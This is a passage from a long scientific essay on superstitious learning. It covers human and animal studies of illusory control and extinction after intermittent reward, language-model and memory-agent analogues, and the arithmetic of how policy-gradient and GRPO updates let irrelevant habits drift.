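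By chance, a small sample can also make the drug look worse than it is, but doctors tend to correct that mistake. A doctor who overestimates how often patients recover without the drug will withhold it more often and soon see the true rate, whereas one who underestimates it will keep prescribing and never find out. Experimenters can largely prevent the illusion by telling people to test the drug rather than try to cure everyone, and to withhold it about half the time. This is harder for someone in pain, or for any agent that has to earn as much reward as it can while it learns.

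### Confidence when little goes wrong

One set of results appears to point the other way. In experiments by Aeschleman and colleagues, which Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, some people tried to keep the word "good" on a computer screen and others tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing. The words came and went regardless of what anyone did. They appeared every six seconds or every six minutes in the first experiment, and every 15 seconds or never in the second. The people who rarely or never saw "bad" were the most confident that they had found a working method, and in the first experiment they also claimed the most control. Aeschleman and colleagues concluded that superstition is more likely when people are trying to escape something unpleasant, especially if it is rare.

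But for someone trying to prevent "bad", every moment without it is a success, so a person who sees it once in six minutes is succeeding almost all the time. These results may therefore be another case of the outcome-density effect. If so, counting events is misleading, because an agent that is rarely punished may believe in its rituals as firmly as one that is often rewarded. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also criticize this study, among others, for relying on self-report.

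### Does false control keep people going?

Studer and colleagues tested whether the illusion affects later behaviour. In their first experiment, 70 adults spent 90 rounds trying to light the bulb, which came on in 70%, 50% or 30% of rounds regardless of their choices. They then played for money, with the bulb lighting half the time for everyone, and the payment for each success fell from ten cents to one. Participants could stop at any point, up to a limit of 200 rounds.

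| Earlier success rate | Average rounds before stopping |
|---|---|
| 70% | 169 |
| 50% | 159 |
| 30% | 148 |

Participants who felt ten points more control played about 12 more rounds. The limit on rounds probably hid part of the difference, since 48 of the 70 participants reached it. However, the experiment doesn't separate a sense of control from optimism. People who had just seen the bulb light 70% of the time may have expected it to keep lighting often, whether or not they thought they controlled it.

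The second experiment makes the role of perceived control more doubtful. After seeing the bulb light 75% or 25% of the time, the 99 men competed against a fictitious opponent whose success rate rose from 50% to 80% while theirs stayed at 50%. Each round cost two cents to enter. The men from the 75% group stayed in for about 18 more rounds than those from the 25% group, but their ratings of control did not account for the difference. Early success made people persist longer in both experiments, but belief in control, the proposed explanation, predicted persistence in only one. Neither experiment shows how long a habit lasts after reward stops, because the bulb kept lighting and, in the first experiment, paying out.

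### The same task for language models

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave the drug task to three language models released in 2024. They wrote 1,000 null-contingency scenarios, each a list of 20 to 100 patients, and had each model rate every scenario ten times on a scale from 0 to 100. The treatments included invented drugs, drugs with placeholder names such as "Medicine Y", alternative therapies and established medicines. The table compares the models' average ratings with those of the people who used the one-sided scale in the light-and-shock experiments.

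| Who gave the ratings | Average, where 0 is correct |
|---|---|
| People, shock 75% of the time | 56.8 |
| People, shock 50% of the time | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 |

Two of the three models gave lower ratings than the people did, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. Carro and colleagues tested no people and did not consider earlier human results a fair baseline. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) reported that Gemini gave the right answer, exactly 0, in 28.5% of cases and Claude in 12.1%, while GPT-4o-Mini never did.

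The wording of the question probably raised these scores. The scale was one-sided, and its midpoint was labelled "quite effective". The prompt described the experimental drugs as potentially able to resolve the crisis immediately. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not work out the two recovery rates in writing. Some scenarios were about whether paracetamol helps with fever, and a model has good reason to answer yes to that whatever the list shows. Background knowledge cannot fully explain the scores, though, because the models rated invented and placeholder drugs at least as highly as real ones.

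The lists have problems too. Carro and colleagues print one example with 32 patients and say that 80% of them recover, with or without the drug. In the list, 13 treated patients recover and 13 do not, and three untreated patients recover and three do not. The contingency is still null, but the recovery rate is 50%, and 26 of the 32 patients took the drug. The list also opens with all 13 patients who took the drug and recovered. Carro and colleagues suspect that this kind of order could raise ratings, but they did not test this or compare different recovery rates. The study therefore shows that models overrate useless drugs, but not whether they do so more when recovery is frequent.

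Reading a list of patients also differs greatly from acting for reward. This may matter little for the final judgement, since human onlookers formed the same illusions as the people they watched. It matters more for how the evidence arises, because an agent that acts too often creates its own lopsided table, while these models were given theirs.

Newer models show related errors. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, up to GPT-5.2, and 100 people per task. In one task, participants read about two communities and chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good deeds and eight bad ones, and the smaller had nine and four, the same ratio. People chose the smaller community more than 40% of the time, while most of the models chose it significantly less than half the time and,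 on average, less often than people did.

Mai and colleagues interpret this as seeing a link between the larger group and good behaviour, but preferring the larger group can be reasonable. Someone who starts by treating all possible rates of good behaviour as equally likely would estimate a 67.9% chance (19/28) that the next deed by a member of the larger group is good, and a 66.7% chance (10/15) for the smaller group. A model that consistently applies this small difference will pick the larger group in nearly all of its 100 answers, whereas 100 different people will disagree. A lopsided share of choices is therefore only weak evidence that the illusion is strong.

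### Agents that act and keep notes

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake on 30% of spins, for an average loss of 10% of each bet. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. With a fixed $10 bet, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, between 5% and 72% did. With variable bets, the models raised the share of their balance at stake by an average of 58% after a single loss. With fixed bets, the average increase was 10%, which occurred only because the balance had shrunk.

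The chance to change the bet seems to cause the bankruptcies. One small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first stake, and in 85% when it could choose a new one each round under the same limit. Raising the stake after a loss looks superstitious because a larger bet doesn't improve the odds of the next spin, but it could equally be an attempt to win the money back, with no mistaken belief about the odds. Lee and colleagues found language typical of gamblers' errors in the riskier conditions, but some of their prompts hinted at hidden patterns in the machine.

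Many agents now also write down what they have learned and read it before their next attempt. Their false lessons are stored in a text file, whereas reward training builds habits into a model's weights. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes an early design called Reflexion, in which a model writes a critique of each failed attempt. This raised the score on one programming test to 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without it. But an agent that wrongly concludes that an approach always fails may never try it again. Like the doctor who never withholds the drug, it would then never see the results that could correct its belief.

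Something like this may have happened to the agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026). The agents explored a virtual world and recorded their discoveries, and some performed worse after 30 hours than at the start. One had wrongly noted that the Place action could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead. Different agents recorded different errors, and some recorded none. Chance should produce this kind of variation. The link between the false notes and the poor performance is a hypothesis.

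A lesson can also harm an agent by replacing a check it used to make. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that was asked which of a user's software projects had more than 100 stars. The correct answer was "N/A", and the agent stored the advice to return N/A if no project passed the threshold. It then gave that answer on three related tasks where some projects did pass, and failed all eight attempts at each. The component that wrote the lesson could see the official answer. In a later version, the developers hid the answer and excluded lucky successes from the material used to write lessons. The new lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and the agent succeeded every time. The developers made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to luck.

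Agents sometimes follow a false lesson even after identifying the correct answer. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory associated Tuesday with doubling a number. Given a problem whose answer was 61, the agent identified 61 as correct but answered 122. The test's designers supplied the false association, so the case shows that a spurious cue in memory can influence an agent's answer, but not that agents pick up such cues by chance.

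Chance has more influence when an agent judges its own work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes how agents that judge their own attempts can store lessons that are consistent with one another but wrong. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites work in which self-awarded rewards inflated the value of mistaken episodes, which the agents then reused. An agent that judges itself too generously experiences frequent success whatever it does, the condition that gives people the strongest illusions of control. *Lessons from Luck* also cites repeated runs of two self-improving systems in which results varied widely and depended on task order, as one would expect if early accidents had lasting effects.

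Written lessons at least make the intervention test easy. In *Is this machine playing?*, the researchers copied three of the experienced agents, erased every mention of one technique from each copy's memory, and ran the originals and copies on the same four tasks. The edits removed or changed particular abilities, which showed that the notes affected what the agents did.

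## Why intermittently rewarded habits last

The light-bulb experiments did not establish how long a habit lasts once reward stops. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1940s, mostly with actions or signals that actually led to reward. They call the decline of a learned action after its reward stops, while the animal or person can still learn, extinction. Animals and people usually take longer to give up an action that was rewarded only some of the time than one that was rewarded reliably. This is the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

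### The effect in rats and children

Chan and Harris (2019), in *The partial reinforcement extinction effect*, taught rats to expect food after a signal, then stopped the food. Rats that had received food on a third of trials took about three times as many trials to start giving up as rats that had received it every time, and those that had received it on a fifth of trials took five times as many. Rewarding fewer trials normally also means less food per minute of signal, which might itself affect the result, so Chan and Harris lengthened the always-rewarded signal to equalize the rate. In one comparison, a 10-second signal brought food a third of the time and a 30-second signal always did. The 10-second signal still took longer to lose its effect.

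Segers, Beckers and colleagues (2018), in *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children*, studied 87 children aged six to ten. Pictures of a sun and a moon appeared in a sequence of two, and the child had to press the matching buttons in reverse order. Every correct answer earned a coin for 39 of the children, while only 60% of correct answers did for the other 48. After 120 trials the coins stopped, and the children completed another 80 trials.

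| | Coin for every correct answer | Coin for 60% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct while coins were available | 74.9% | 65.7% |
| Correct after the coins stopped | 51.3% | 58.7% |

The children who received occasional coins learned the rule less well but kept to it better. The evidence for persistence is weaker than it looks in the table. A gap of 7.3 points between groups of this size is not statistically significant by itself (p is about 0.10), and becomes significant only after adjusting for how well each child was doing at the end of training (p = 0.008). On half the trials the same picture appeared twice, so the reverse order was the same as the original, and a child who just copied the screen would have scored 50%. An average of 51.3% therefore doesn't mean that the children were still using the rule half the time.

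Occasional reward makes a behavior less frequent during training, and this loss may outweigh the later gain in persistence. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), Hochman and Erev found that occasional reward made people more likely to keep choosing an option after the reward stopped, but reduced their choices of that option during training by much more. They also cite a field study in which tree planters were less productive when pay was occasional, even when it was higher on average.

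In these experiments, the signal did predict the rats' food and the correct buttons did earn the children's coins until the rewards stopped. Applying the effect to superstitions is therefore an inference. It is a natural one because a useless action is followed by reward only occasionally, by chance, and Skinner's pigeon that hopped more than 10,000 times after its food stopped would fit. But if free reward continues, the agent has no loss to notice and must learn instead that its action makes no difference, which extinction experiments do not test.

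### Noticing that reward has stopped

The simplest explanation is that when rewards were only occasional, it is hard to notice that they have stopped. The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* attributes an early version of this idea to Mowrer and Jones, who held that extinction involves learning to tell a situation without reward from the earlier, rewarded one. An animal that has received food on every trial can tell that something has changed the first time food is missing, while an animal used to trials without food needs more of them to tell.

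The less often a habit was rewarded, the longer it takes to tell that the rewards have stopped. If each trial is rewarded with probability p, the chance of n unrewarded trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.5, five unrewarded trials in a row have a probability of about 3%, so they are fairly good evidence that the rewards have stopped. When p is 0.2, the probability is 33%, so they are only weak evidence, and it takes 14 unrewarded trials to bring the probability below 5%.

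In *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, Gallistel (2012) argues that evolution should have given animals nearly optimal ways to detect such changes. A companion article by Gallistel cites the experimental finding that the number of trials to extinction is inversely proportional to the earlier probability of reward, and asks whether an optimal detector would behave the same way. The runs above nearly fit this relationship, since cutting p from a third to a fifth raises the required number from 8 to 14.

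However, noticing the change cannot be the whole explanation, because always-rewarded animals could stop after one unrewarded trial but don't. Evidence from rats also counts against the idea that unrewarded trials in training simply make extinction feel familiar. If they did, unrewarded trials before training should make occasional reward feel familiar too, and change how quickly animals learn under it. Chan tested this in *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* and found no difference in learning under either occasional or constant reward.

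### Frustration and memory

According to Amsel's frustration theory, an animal becomes frustrated when it expects food and gets none. An animal that has always been fed first feels this frustration in extinction, when the food stops, and the frustration drives it away. An animal that has been fed only occasionally has often been frustrated, tried again and found food. It has learned to associate frustration with success, so it carries on during extinction.

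The evidence that frustration helps intermittently rewarded habits last comes mostly from rats. Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta (2019), in *Avian Emotions*, review experiments in which rats ran faster after missing an expected reward, and in which the anti-anxiety drug chlordiazepoxide abolished the partial reinforcement extinction effect, the tendency to persist longer after occasional reward. Pigeons also show this effect, but chlordiazepoxide only delays it in them, and nicotine, which strengthens it in rats, eliminates it. Rats give up sooner after large rewards than after small ones, as expected if losing a larger reward is more frustrating, but pigeons give up later. Papini and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms in rats and pigeons probably differ. Frustration may help explain why rats persist, but animals can apparently persist without it.

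Capaldi's explanation relies on memory rather than emotion. When a trial starts, the animal may still remember how the last one ended. If rewards are intermittent, food sometimes comes on the trial after an unrewarded one, so the memory of going unrewarded becomes a cue for responding. During extinction, when rewards stop, every trial provides this cue, and the animal keeps responding. Animals that were always rewarded have only learned to respond when they remember a reward, so a run of unrewarded trials removes their usual cue and they stop sooner.

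If the memory is brief, long pauses between trials should remove the effect. Papini and colleagues report that toads running for water showed the effect with 15 seconds between trials but not with 300. Pigeons and quail, though, showed it even with one trial a day, so they would have to remember the previous day's result when the new trial began. *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) adds some support for a longer memory, because if the memory of unrewarded trials fades during a delay, the advantage they gave should fade too.

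Both theories have trouble explaining why an animal that learns two signals, one always followed by food and the other only sometimes, can persist longer with the second. The animal has been frustrated before and has carried on after failures, so we might expect it to persist equally with either signal. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, note that frustration theory does not account for this result. Capaldi's theory has much the same problem unless the memories are specific to each signal.

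In *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024) suggest that unrewarded responses create a separate, inhibitory link between the signal and the response. In their pigeons, the partial reinforcement extinction effect appeared only where such a link could have formed. This suggests that the effect depends on what the bird did on the unrewarded trials as well as on the missing food.

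### Counting the missing rewards

Gallistel and Gibbon proposed that animals give up after missing a certain number of *expected* rewards. If the limit is ten, an animal that always received food reaches it in ten trials. An animal fed on a third of trials expects only one reward every three trials, so it needs 30, and an animal fed on a fifth needs 50. Chan and Harris found these same ratios of three and five.

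An animal could count the missing rewards by trials or by time. The rats seem to have counted by trials, because the effect remained when Chan and Harris equalized the food per second of signal. Chan tested this more directly by giving rats trained on occasional reward either more extinction trials or longer ones. More trials eliminated their extra persistence, but longer ones did not. The size of the reward seems to matter less. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb compared a signal that brought one food pellet with one that brought two, and found no reliable difference in extinction even though the rate of food differed. They attribute the extra persistence after occasional reward to what animals learn from unrewarded trials.

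But counting trials does not fully explain persistence, even in rats. In another of Chan's experiments, rats kept receiving some food during extinction, though much less often than before, and those trained with occasional rewards still persisted longer. Chan concluded that rats learn both how often a trial brings food and how long food takes to arrive, which theories based only on trials or only on time do not predict.

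A result from mice is harder to explain. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, gave mice a sugar pellet after half of their 10-second signals or after all of their 20-second signals. When the pellets stopped, the mice gave up equally fast on both. One experiment compared two groups, with 31 mice in all, and another trained 16 mice on both kinds of signal. The mice did know the difference in probability, because when a signal ended without a pellet, they checked the food tray more often if that signal had always been followed by food. But they didn't use this knowledge to decide how long to persist during the signal.

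The statistical evidence for no effect was modest, only two or three times stronger than the evidence for an effect. Still, *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* also reports no effect, in mice of the same strain trained to fear a signal. Sanderson and colleagues cite other mouse studies that did find the effect, in a runway and in learned fear, but those studies did not equalize the rate of reward. The effect is common, but it depends on the species and the procedure.

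Nevin's behavioural momentum theory predicts mixed results because occasional reward has two opposing effects. A habit with a richer history of reward should be harder to stop, just as a heavier moving object is, so occasional reward should make a habit less persistent. But occasional reward also makes extinction more like training, which slows the decline. The result depends on which effect is stronger, so the theory helps to explain why people or animals in some experiments persisted longer after constant reward. However, a theory with two opposing effects can be made to fit almost any result afterwards, so it is informative only if their strengths are measured in advance.

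Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, see persistence after occasional reward as an evolved strategy for surviving in unpredictable environments. An animal that abandons a feeding place after one empty visit may lose a good source of food. This explanation could hold whatever mechanism produces the persistence, but a program has no such evolutionary history. If a program persists in the same way, the reason must be its learning rule or its training.

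### Why the simplest learner does the opposite

The simplest error-correcting learner keeps one number, V, as its estimate of the reward for an action. After each trial it moves V a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

V(new) = V + 0.1 × (reward − V)

If every trial earns a reward of 1, V settles at 1. If half the trials do, V hovers around 0.5. Once reward stops, each trial multiplies V by 0.9. Suppose the learner gives up when V falls below 0.1. It gives up after 22 trials if V starts at 1 (0.9²² ≈ 0.098), but after only 16 if V starts at 0.5 (0.5 × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.093). The learner therefore gives up sooner after occasional reward, whereas the rats and children persisted longer.

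The table compares this learner with two of the explanations above. The change detector gives up when its current run of failures is so long that it had less than a 5% chance of occurring during training. The counter gives up after missing ten expected rewards, an arbitrary limit chosen for illustration.

| Trials rewarded in training | Error-correcting learner | Change detector | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
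| All | 22 trials | 1 trial | 10 trials |
| Half | 16 trials | 5 trials | 20 trials |
| A third | 12 trials | 8 trials | 30 trials |
| A fifth | 7 trials | 14 trials | 50 trials |

Changing the learning rate would alter the numbers in the first column but not their order. Changing the definition of giving up helps only a little. If the learner gives up once V has halved, it takes seven trials from any starting value, which removes the reverse effect but does not produce the usual one. The learner keeps no record of how often it failed during training. After occasional reward it has a lower expectation, which takes less time to unlearn.

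### Learners that work out what situation they are in

The simple learner also has trouble explaining why animals often resume an extinguished habit quickly, because in that learner extinction erases the habit. *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007), by Redish and colleagues, addresses this by adding a second process. The agent still learns the value of each action by correcting errors, but it also sorts what it observes into situations and keeps separate values for each. When reward stops, it can classify what it observes as a new situation and learn that the action goes unrewarded there. The old value stays intact, and the agent can use it again if the old situation seems to return.

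Intermittent reward can produce the partial reinforcement extinction effect if the agent uses the time since its last reward to recognize its situation (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013, *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*). An agent that has always received reward has never experienced a long gap, so after a few failures it concludes that the situation is new and stops using the old value. An agent on occasional reward has experienced many gaps. The first failures resemble those gaps, so it keeps acting on the value it learned in training.

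Gershman and colleagues tested a related prediction in rats. If a sudden change makes an animal create a new memory, a gradual change might make it revise the old one. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a foot-shock three times, then played the tone 24 more times the next day. One group received no more shocks. A second received five shocks at growing intervals, so the shocks gradually became less frequent. A third also received five, but mostly at shrinking intervals. No group received a shock with the last nine tones.

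By the end, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they froze, the usual sign of fear in rats. In one experiment, Gershman and colleagues then gave the rats two shocks without the tone and tested them a day later. Rats froze for 54% of the tone if their shocks had stopped abruptly, 56% if the shocks had become more frequent, and 32% if the shocks had faded out. In a separate experiment without those two shocks, the rats whose shocks had faded out also showed less fear than the others a month later, though the difference was smaller.

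The comparison between the two groups that received five shocks is the most useful, because only the timing of the shocks differed. It supports the idea that an abrupt change can hide a learned reaction without removing it. But the shocks came during extinction, so the experiment did not test the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Gershman and colleagues predict that occasional reward in training should also make a habit less likely to return after extinction, because the animal would revise its original memory. If so, a habit rewarded only occasionally could take longer to extinguish but be removed more completely.

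Lowe and colleagues propose a different addition, which treats the expectation of no reward as a cue. Their model learns how large a reward to expect and how likely that reward is to be missing. Both expectations can then influence which action the agent chooses, as can direct links from signals to actions.

They used the model to explain two experiments with opposite results. In the first, by Kruse and Overmier, rats heard one of two sounds and had to press a different lever for each. A correct press always produced food on one lever, but only half the time on the other. During training, the rats could learn to associate expecting disappointment with pressing the half-rewarded lever. When all food stopped, they came to expect disappointment after both sounds. This expectation made them more likely to press the half-rewarded lever, so they persisted longer with it.

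In the second experiment, by Svartdal, people saw a red or green light, and one colour signalled more frequent reward than the other. The correct response to both was to reverse a sequence of two button presses, so expecting disappointment could not favour one response over another. People persisted longer with the colour that had been rewarded more often. Segers and colleagues based their children's game on this task but gave each child only one rate of reward, and found the usual effect. Small changes in procedure can therefore reverse the result, even when the rewards are similar.

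### Programs and frozen weights

A program will not automatically hold on to occasionally rewarded habits. An agent that learns only an average value should drop them sooner than habits that were rewarded every time. An agent with some record of past failures, or some way of inferring that its situation has changed, could keep them longer. A language model may well be able to do this, because it can read earlier attempts and their results in its context, the text it works from. It might treat ten failures very differently if earlier attempts had always succeeded than if they had succeeded one time in five.

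This would be a change in behaviour without any change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally freeze the weights before releasing a model, so no amount of later use without reward can extinguish a habit stored in them. A user can get the model to drop the habit for the rest of a conversation, and an agent that keeps notes may carry the correction beyond that conversation, but a new copy without those notes will start with the habit again. That a habit persists in a released model, as the habit of mentioning goblins did in OpenAI's models, is therefore no evidence that it was rewarded intermittently, because a habit rewarded every time would persist just as well.

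Extinguishing a habit in a model's weights requires further training, and even that may not be enough. When all reward stops in an extinction experiment, a rat can learn from the long run of failures that follows, but GRPO updates the weights only when some attempts score higher than others.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the partial reinforcement extinction effect in language models or in deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that deep reinforcement learning agents can rely too much on their early experience and neglect useful evidence that comes later. Periodically resetting part of the agent improved its performance. They attribute this kind of persistence to repeated training on early data, and their results don't show whether occasional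 reward makes a habit last longer.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train copies of one agent to perform an action equally often, rewarding some copies every time and others a third of the time. They could then stop rewarding the action, continue training, and count how many attempts each copy made before giving it up. Another action would have to keep earning rewards so that the training method still had differences in reward to learn from. Repeating the test with frozen weights and the reward history in the model's context would distinguish persistence due to stored values from persistence due to using that history. To apply the result to superstitions, researchers would also need a version in which the original action never caused the reward.

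## What the learning rules predict, and tests in small agents

Suppose an agent sometimes hums before it attempts a task. Humming does not affect the reward, and the agent hums as often in good attempts as in bad ones. On average across training runs, the rules that most programs use to adjust their policies do not make such an agent hum more, but a single run can end with an agent that always hums.

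### A push that averages zero

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, write the standard update, known as the policy gradient, like this:

θ(new) = θ + (α/N) × Σ (rᵢ − b) × ∇ log π(aᵢ)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the learning rate and N is the number of attempts in the update. The last factor is the direction in which moving θ makes action aᵢ more likely. How far θ moves depends on the reward rᵢ minus a reference level b, called the baseline, which we set to zero for now.

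For humming, one number is enough. Let p be the chance that the agent hums, and let θ be the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and about 4.6 when p is 99%. An attempt with humming raises the log-odds by αr(1 − p), and a silent attempt lowers them by αrp. The average push is therefore

p × αr(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αrp = 0

Suppose the agent hums in a tenth of its attempts, α is 0.1 and every attempt earns a reward of 1. Then each hum raises the log-odds of humming by 0.09 and each silent attempt lowers them by 0.01, so one hum cancels nine silences. But in ten attempts, the agent hums exactly once only 39% of the time. Otherwise, chance strengthens or weakens the habit. Averaging over four times as many attempts halves the typical change, which is why Iskander and colleagues enlarged their batches when they worried about superstition in their skating game.

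### Where the drift leads

The combined effect of many small random changes depends on the learning rule. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes an old and simple rule called linear reward-inaction, which moves an action's probability a fraction α of the way to 1 when the action succeeds and leaves it unchanged when the action fails. If α is 0.1 and the agent hums half the time, a rewarded hum raises the chance of humming to 55%, and a rewarded silence lowers it to 45%.

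If humming and silence earn reward equally often, the average change in the probability of humming is again zero, so its average over many runs stays at the starting value. The survey also notes that an agent using this rule always ends up choosing a single action every time. The final probability of humming in each run is therefore either 0 or 1, and the share of runs that end in permanent humming must equal the starting probability. An agent that begins by humming 10% of the time will end up always humming in 10% of runs and never humming in the other 90%.

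Rare reward slows this process but doesn't change these odds, because under this rule the agent doesn't update after unrewarded attempts. Each reward multiplies p(1 − p), a measure of how undecided the agent is, by 1 − α² on average. When α is 0.1, this measure halves every 69 rewards on average. That takes 69 attempts if every attempt is rewarded, and about 3,450 if 2% are.

A learning rate of 0.01 raises the 69 rewards to about 6,900, but the agent still ends up with an arbitrary choice. Slow learning is more useful when one action is better, because the designer can make the chance of settling on the worse action as small as they want by lowering the learning rate. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* points out that this chance never reaches zero while the learning rate stays fixed.

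The policy gradient usually works with a softmax policy, which turns adjustable scores into probabilities. It behaves differently because, without a baseline, the log-odds have no average trend. As the agent comes to favor one action, the upward and downward steps in the log-odds become unequal in size. With α at 0.1 and a 99% probability of humming, nearly every attempt raises the log-odds by 0.001, and the rare silent attempt lowers them by 0.099. The log-odds typically take about 400 attempts to drift by one unit when the probability of humming is 50%, and about 10,000 when it is 99%.

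The log-odds therefore linger near the extremes but never settle there. A balanced random walk with steps of limited size cannot drift in one direction forever, so an agent that never stopped training would keep swinging between almost always humming and almost never humming. Real training does stop, and after a long run the agent will probably be near one extreme or the other.

People who study evolutionary search methods call this genetic drift. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) considers programs that keep a probability for each yes-or-no feature of a solution. If a feature doesn't affect the solution's quality, random fluctuations still move its probability towards 0 or 1, where it tends to stay longer.

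### Baselines and early commitment

When b is zero, every reward reinforces whatever the agent has just done. If the reward is certain, setting b equal to it removes the drift completely, because r − b is then zero. If the reward is uncertain, a common choice for b is the average reward. The table shows the average of (r − b)², which is proportional to the variance of the push on humming.

| Chance of reward, with or without humming | No baseline | Baseline at the average reward |
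|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.0196 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Without a baseline, accidental reinforcement is greatest when reward is frequent, which matches the results from pigeons and from people judging useless drugs. With a baseline, it is greatest when half the attempts succeed and disappears when all of them do. But the baseline barely helps when reward is rare. If 2% of attempts succeed, it removes only a fiftieth of the variance. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022), which treats learning as a steady trend plus random scatter, likewise finds that the scatter grows with the variance of the rewards.

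A badly chosen baseline can even make an agent settle on an action that yields less reward than the alternative. Chung and colleagues simulated a choice between one action that always gave a reward of 1 and another that always gave 0. They set the baseline at −1, so even the worthless action looked better than expected. They also used the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes a larger change when the agent picks an unlikely action. They ran 100 simulations of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The agent got stuck on the worthless action in 5% of runs at the lowest rate, 14% at the middle rate and 22% at the highest.

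Another simulation by Chung and colleagues suggests that a baseline can lead agents to settle on a worse action for reasons other than noise. Three actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agents initially chose the worst one 88% of the time. The simulation compared baselines half a unit above and half a unit below the level that minimizes noise, which produce equally noisy updates. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some runs with the lower one settled on the second best. A low baseline reinforces most choices, so the agent repeats them before it has tried much else, whereas a high baseline makes most choices less likely after they are tried, so the agent keeps exploring.

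Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that the ordinary policy gradient tends towards the best action in the long run, while the natural policy gradient can lock onto any action. They describe a cycle in which the agent samples an action, makes it more likely and so samples it again. They also show that a method with no outside information about which action is best must risk failure to learn faster than a certain rate. They propose training several copies of the agent to reduce that risk.

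These proofs assume that one action is best and that rewards are free of noise, so they don't cover a habit that doesn't affect reward. But the same arithmetic extends to such a tie. Under the natural gradient without a baseline, each rewarded hum raises the log-odds of humming by at least α, no matter how often the agent already hums. The chance of silence then falls so fast that a lucky run of hums can continue forever. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the expected reward as the baseline can restore convergence to the best action when there is one. It cites earlier suggestions that baselines help more by discouraging this kind of commitment than by reducing noise.

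### Groups of eight attempts

GRPO takes its baseline from the group of attempts at the same problem. In the form given by *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of reward in the group)

or zero if all the rewards are the same. With eight attempts, each worth 1 or 0, this gives:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
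|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The variance of the push on an irrelevant habit such as humming is the same in every group with mixed results, even though a lone success gets a very large advantage. The variance depends on the sum of the squared advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation always makes that sum 8. For a lone success the sum is 7 + 7 × (1/7), and for four successes it is 8 × 1. The variance is therefore α²p(1 − p)/8 in both cases.

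What does change with the success rate is how many groups push at all, and in what pattern.

| Success rate | Groups that teach nothing | Lone successes among the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 93% |
| 10% | 43% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 90% | 43% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 85% | under 0.1% |

At a success rate of 2%, all eight attempts in a group fail 85% of the time (0.98⁸). Therefore, only about a seventh as many groups shift an irrelevant habit as at a 50% success rate, so the habit drifts less over a fixed number of attempts when success is rare.

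But useful learning also slows down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of GRPO, finds that a model improves fastest on problems it solves about half the time. If success depends on a single action, raising that action's log-odds by a given amount takes about nine times as many groups of eight at a 2% success rate as at 50%. Over those groups, the push on humming builds up about 1.4 times as much variance. By this rough calculation, rare reward slightly increases drift relative to progress on the task.

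The pattern of the pushes may matter more. If a habit appears in a tenth of attempts, a group with four successes and four failures is as likely to push it up as to push it down by the same amount. In a group with one success, the successful attempt usually lacks the habit, and the update tends to make the habit slightly less likely. One time in ten, the successful attempt contains the habit, and the update makes it much more likely. The average change is still zero, but when success is rare, an unusual habit depends on single lucky attempts to become more common. When failure is rare, an occasional failure that contains the habit makes it much less likely.

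### Does the more common version win?

The analysis so far has treated humming as a separate on/off choice. One can also treat "correct with humming" and "correct without humming" as two different solutions and ask which one persists. Researchers who have modelled this have reached different answers.

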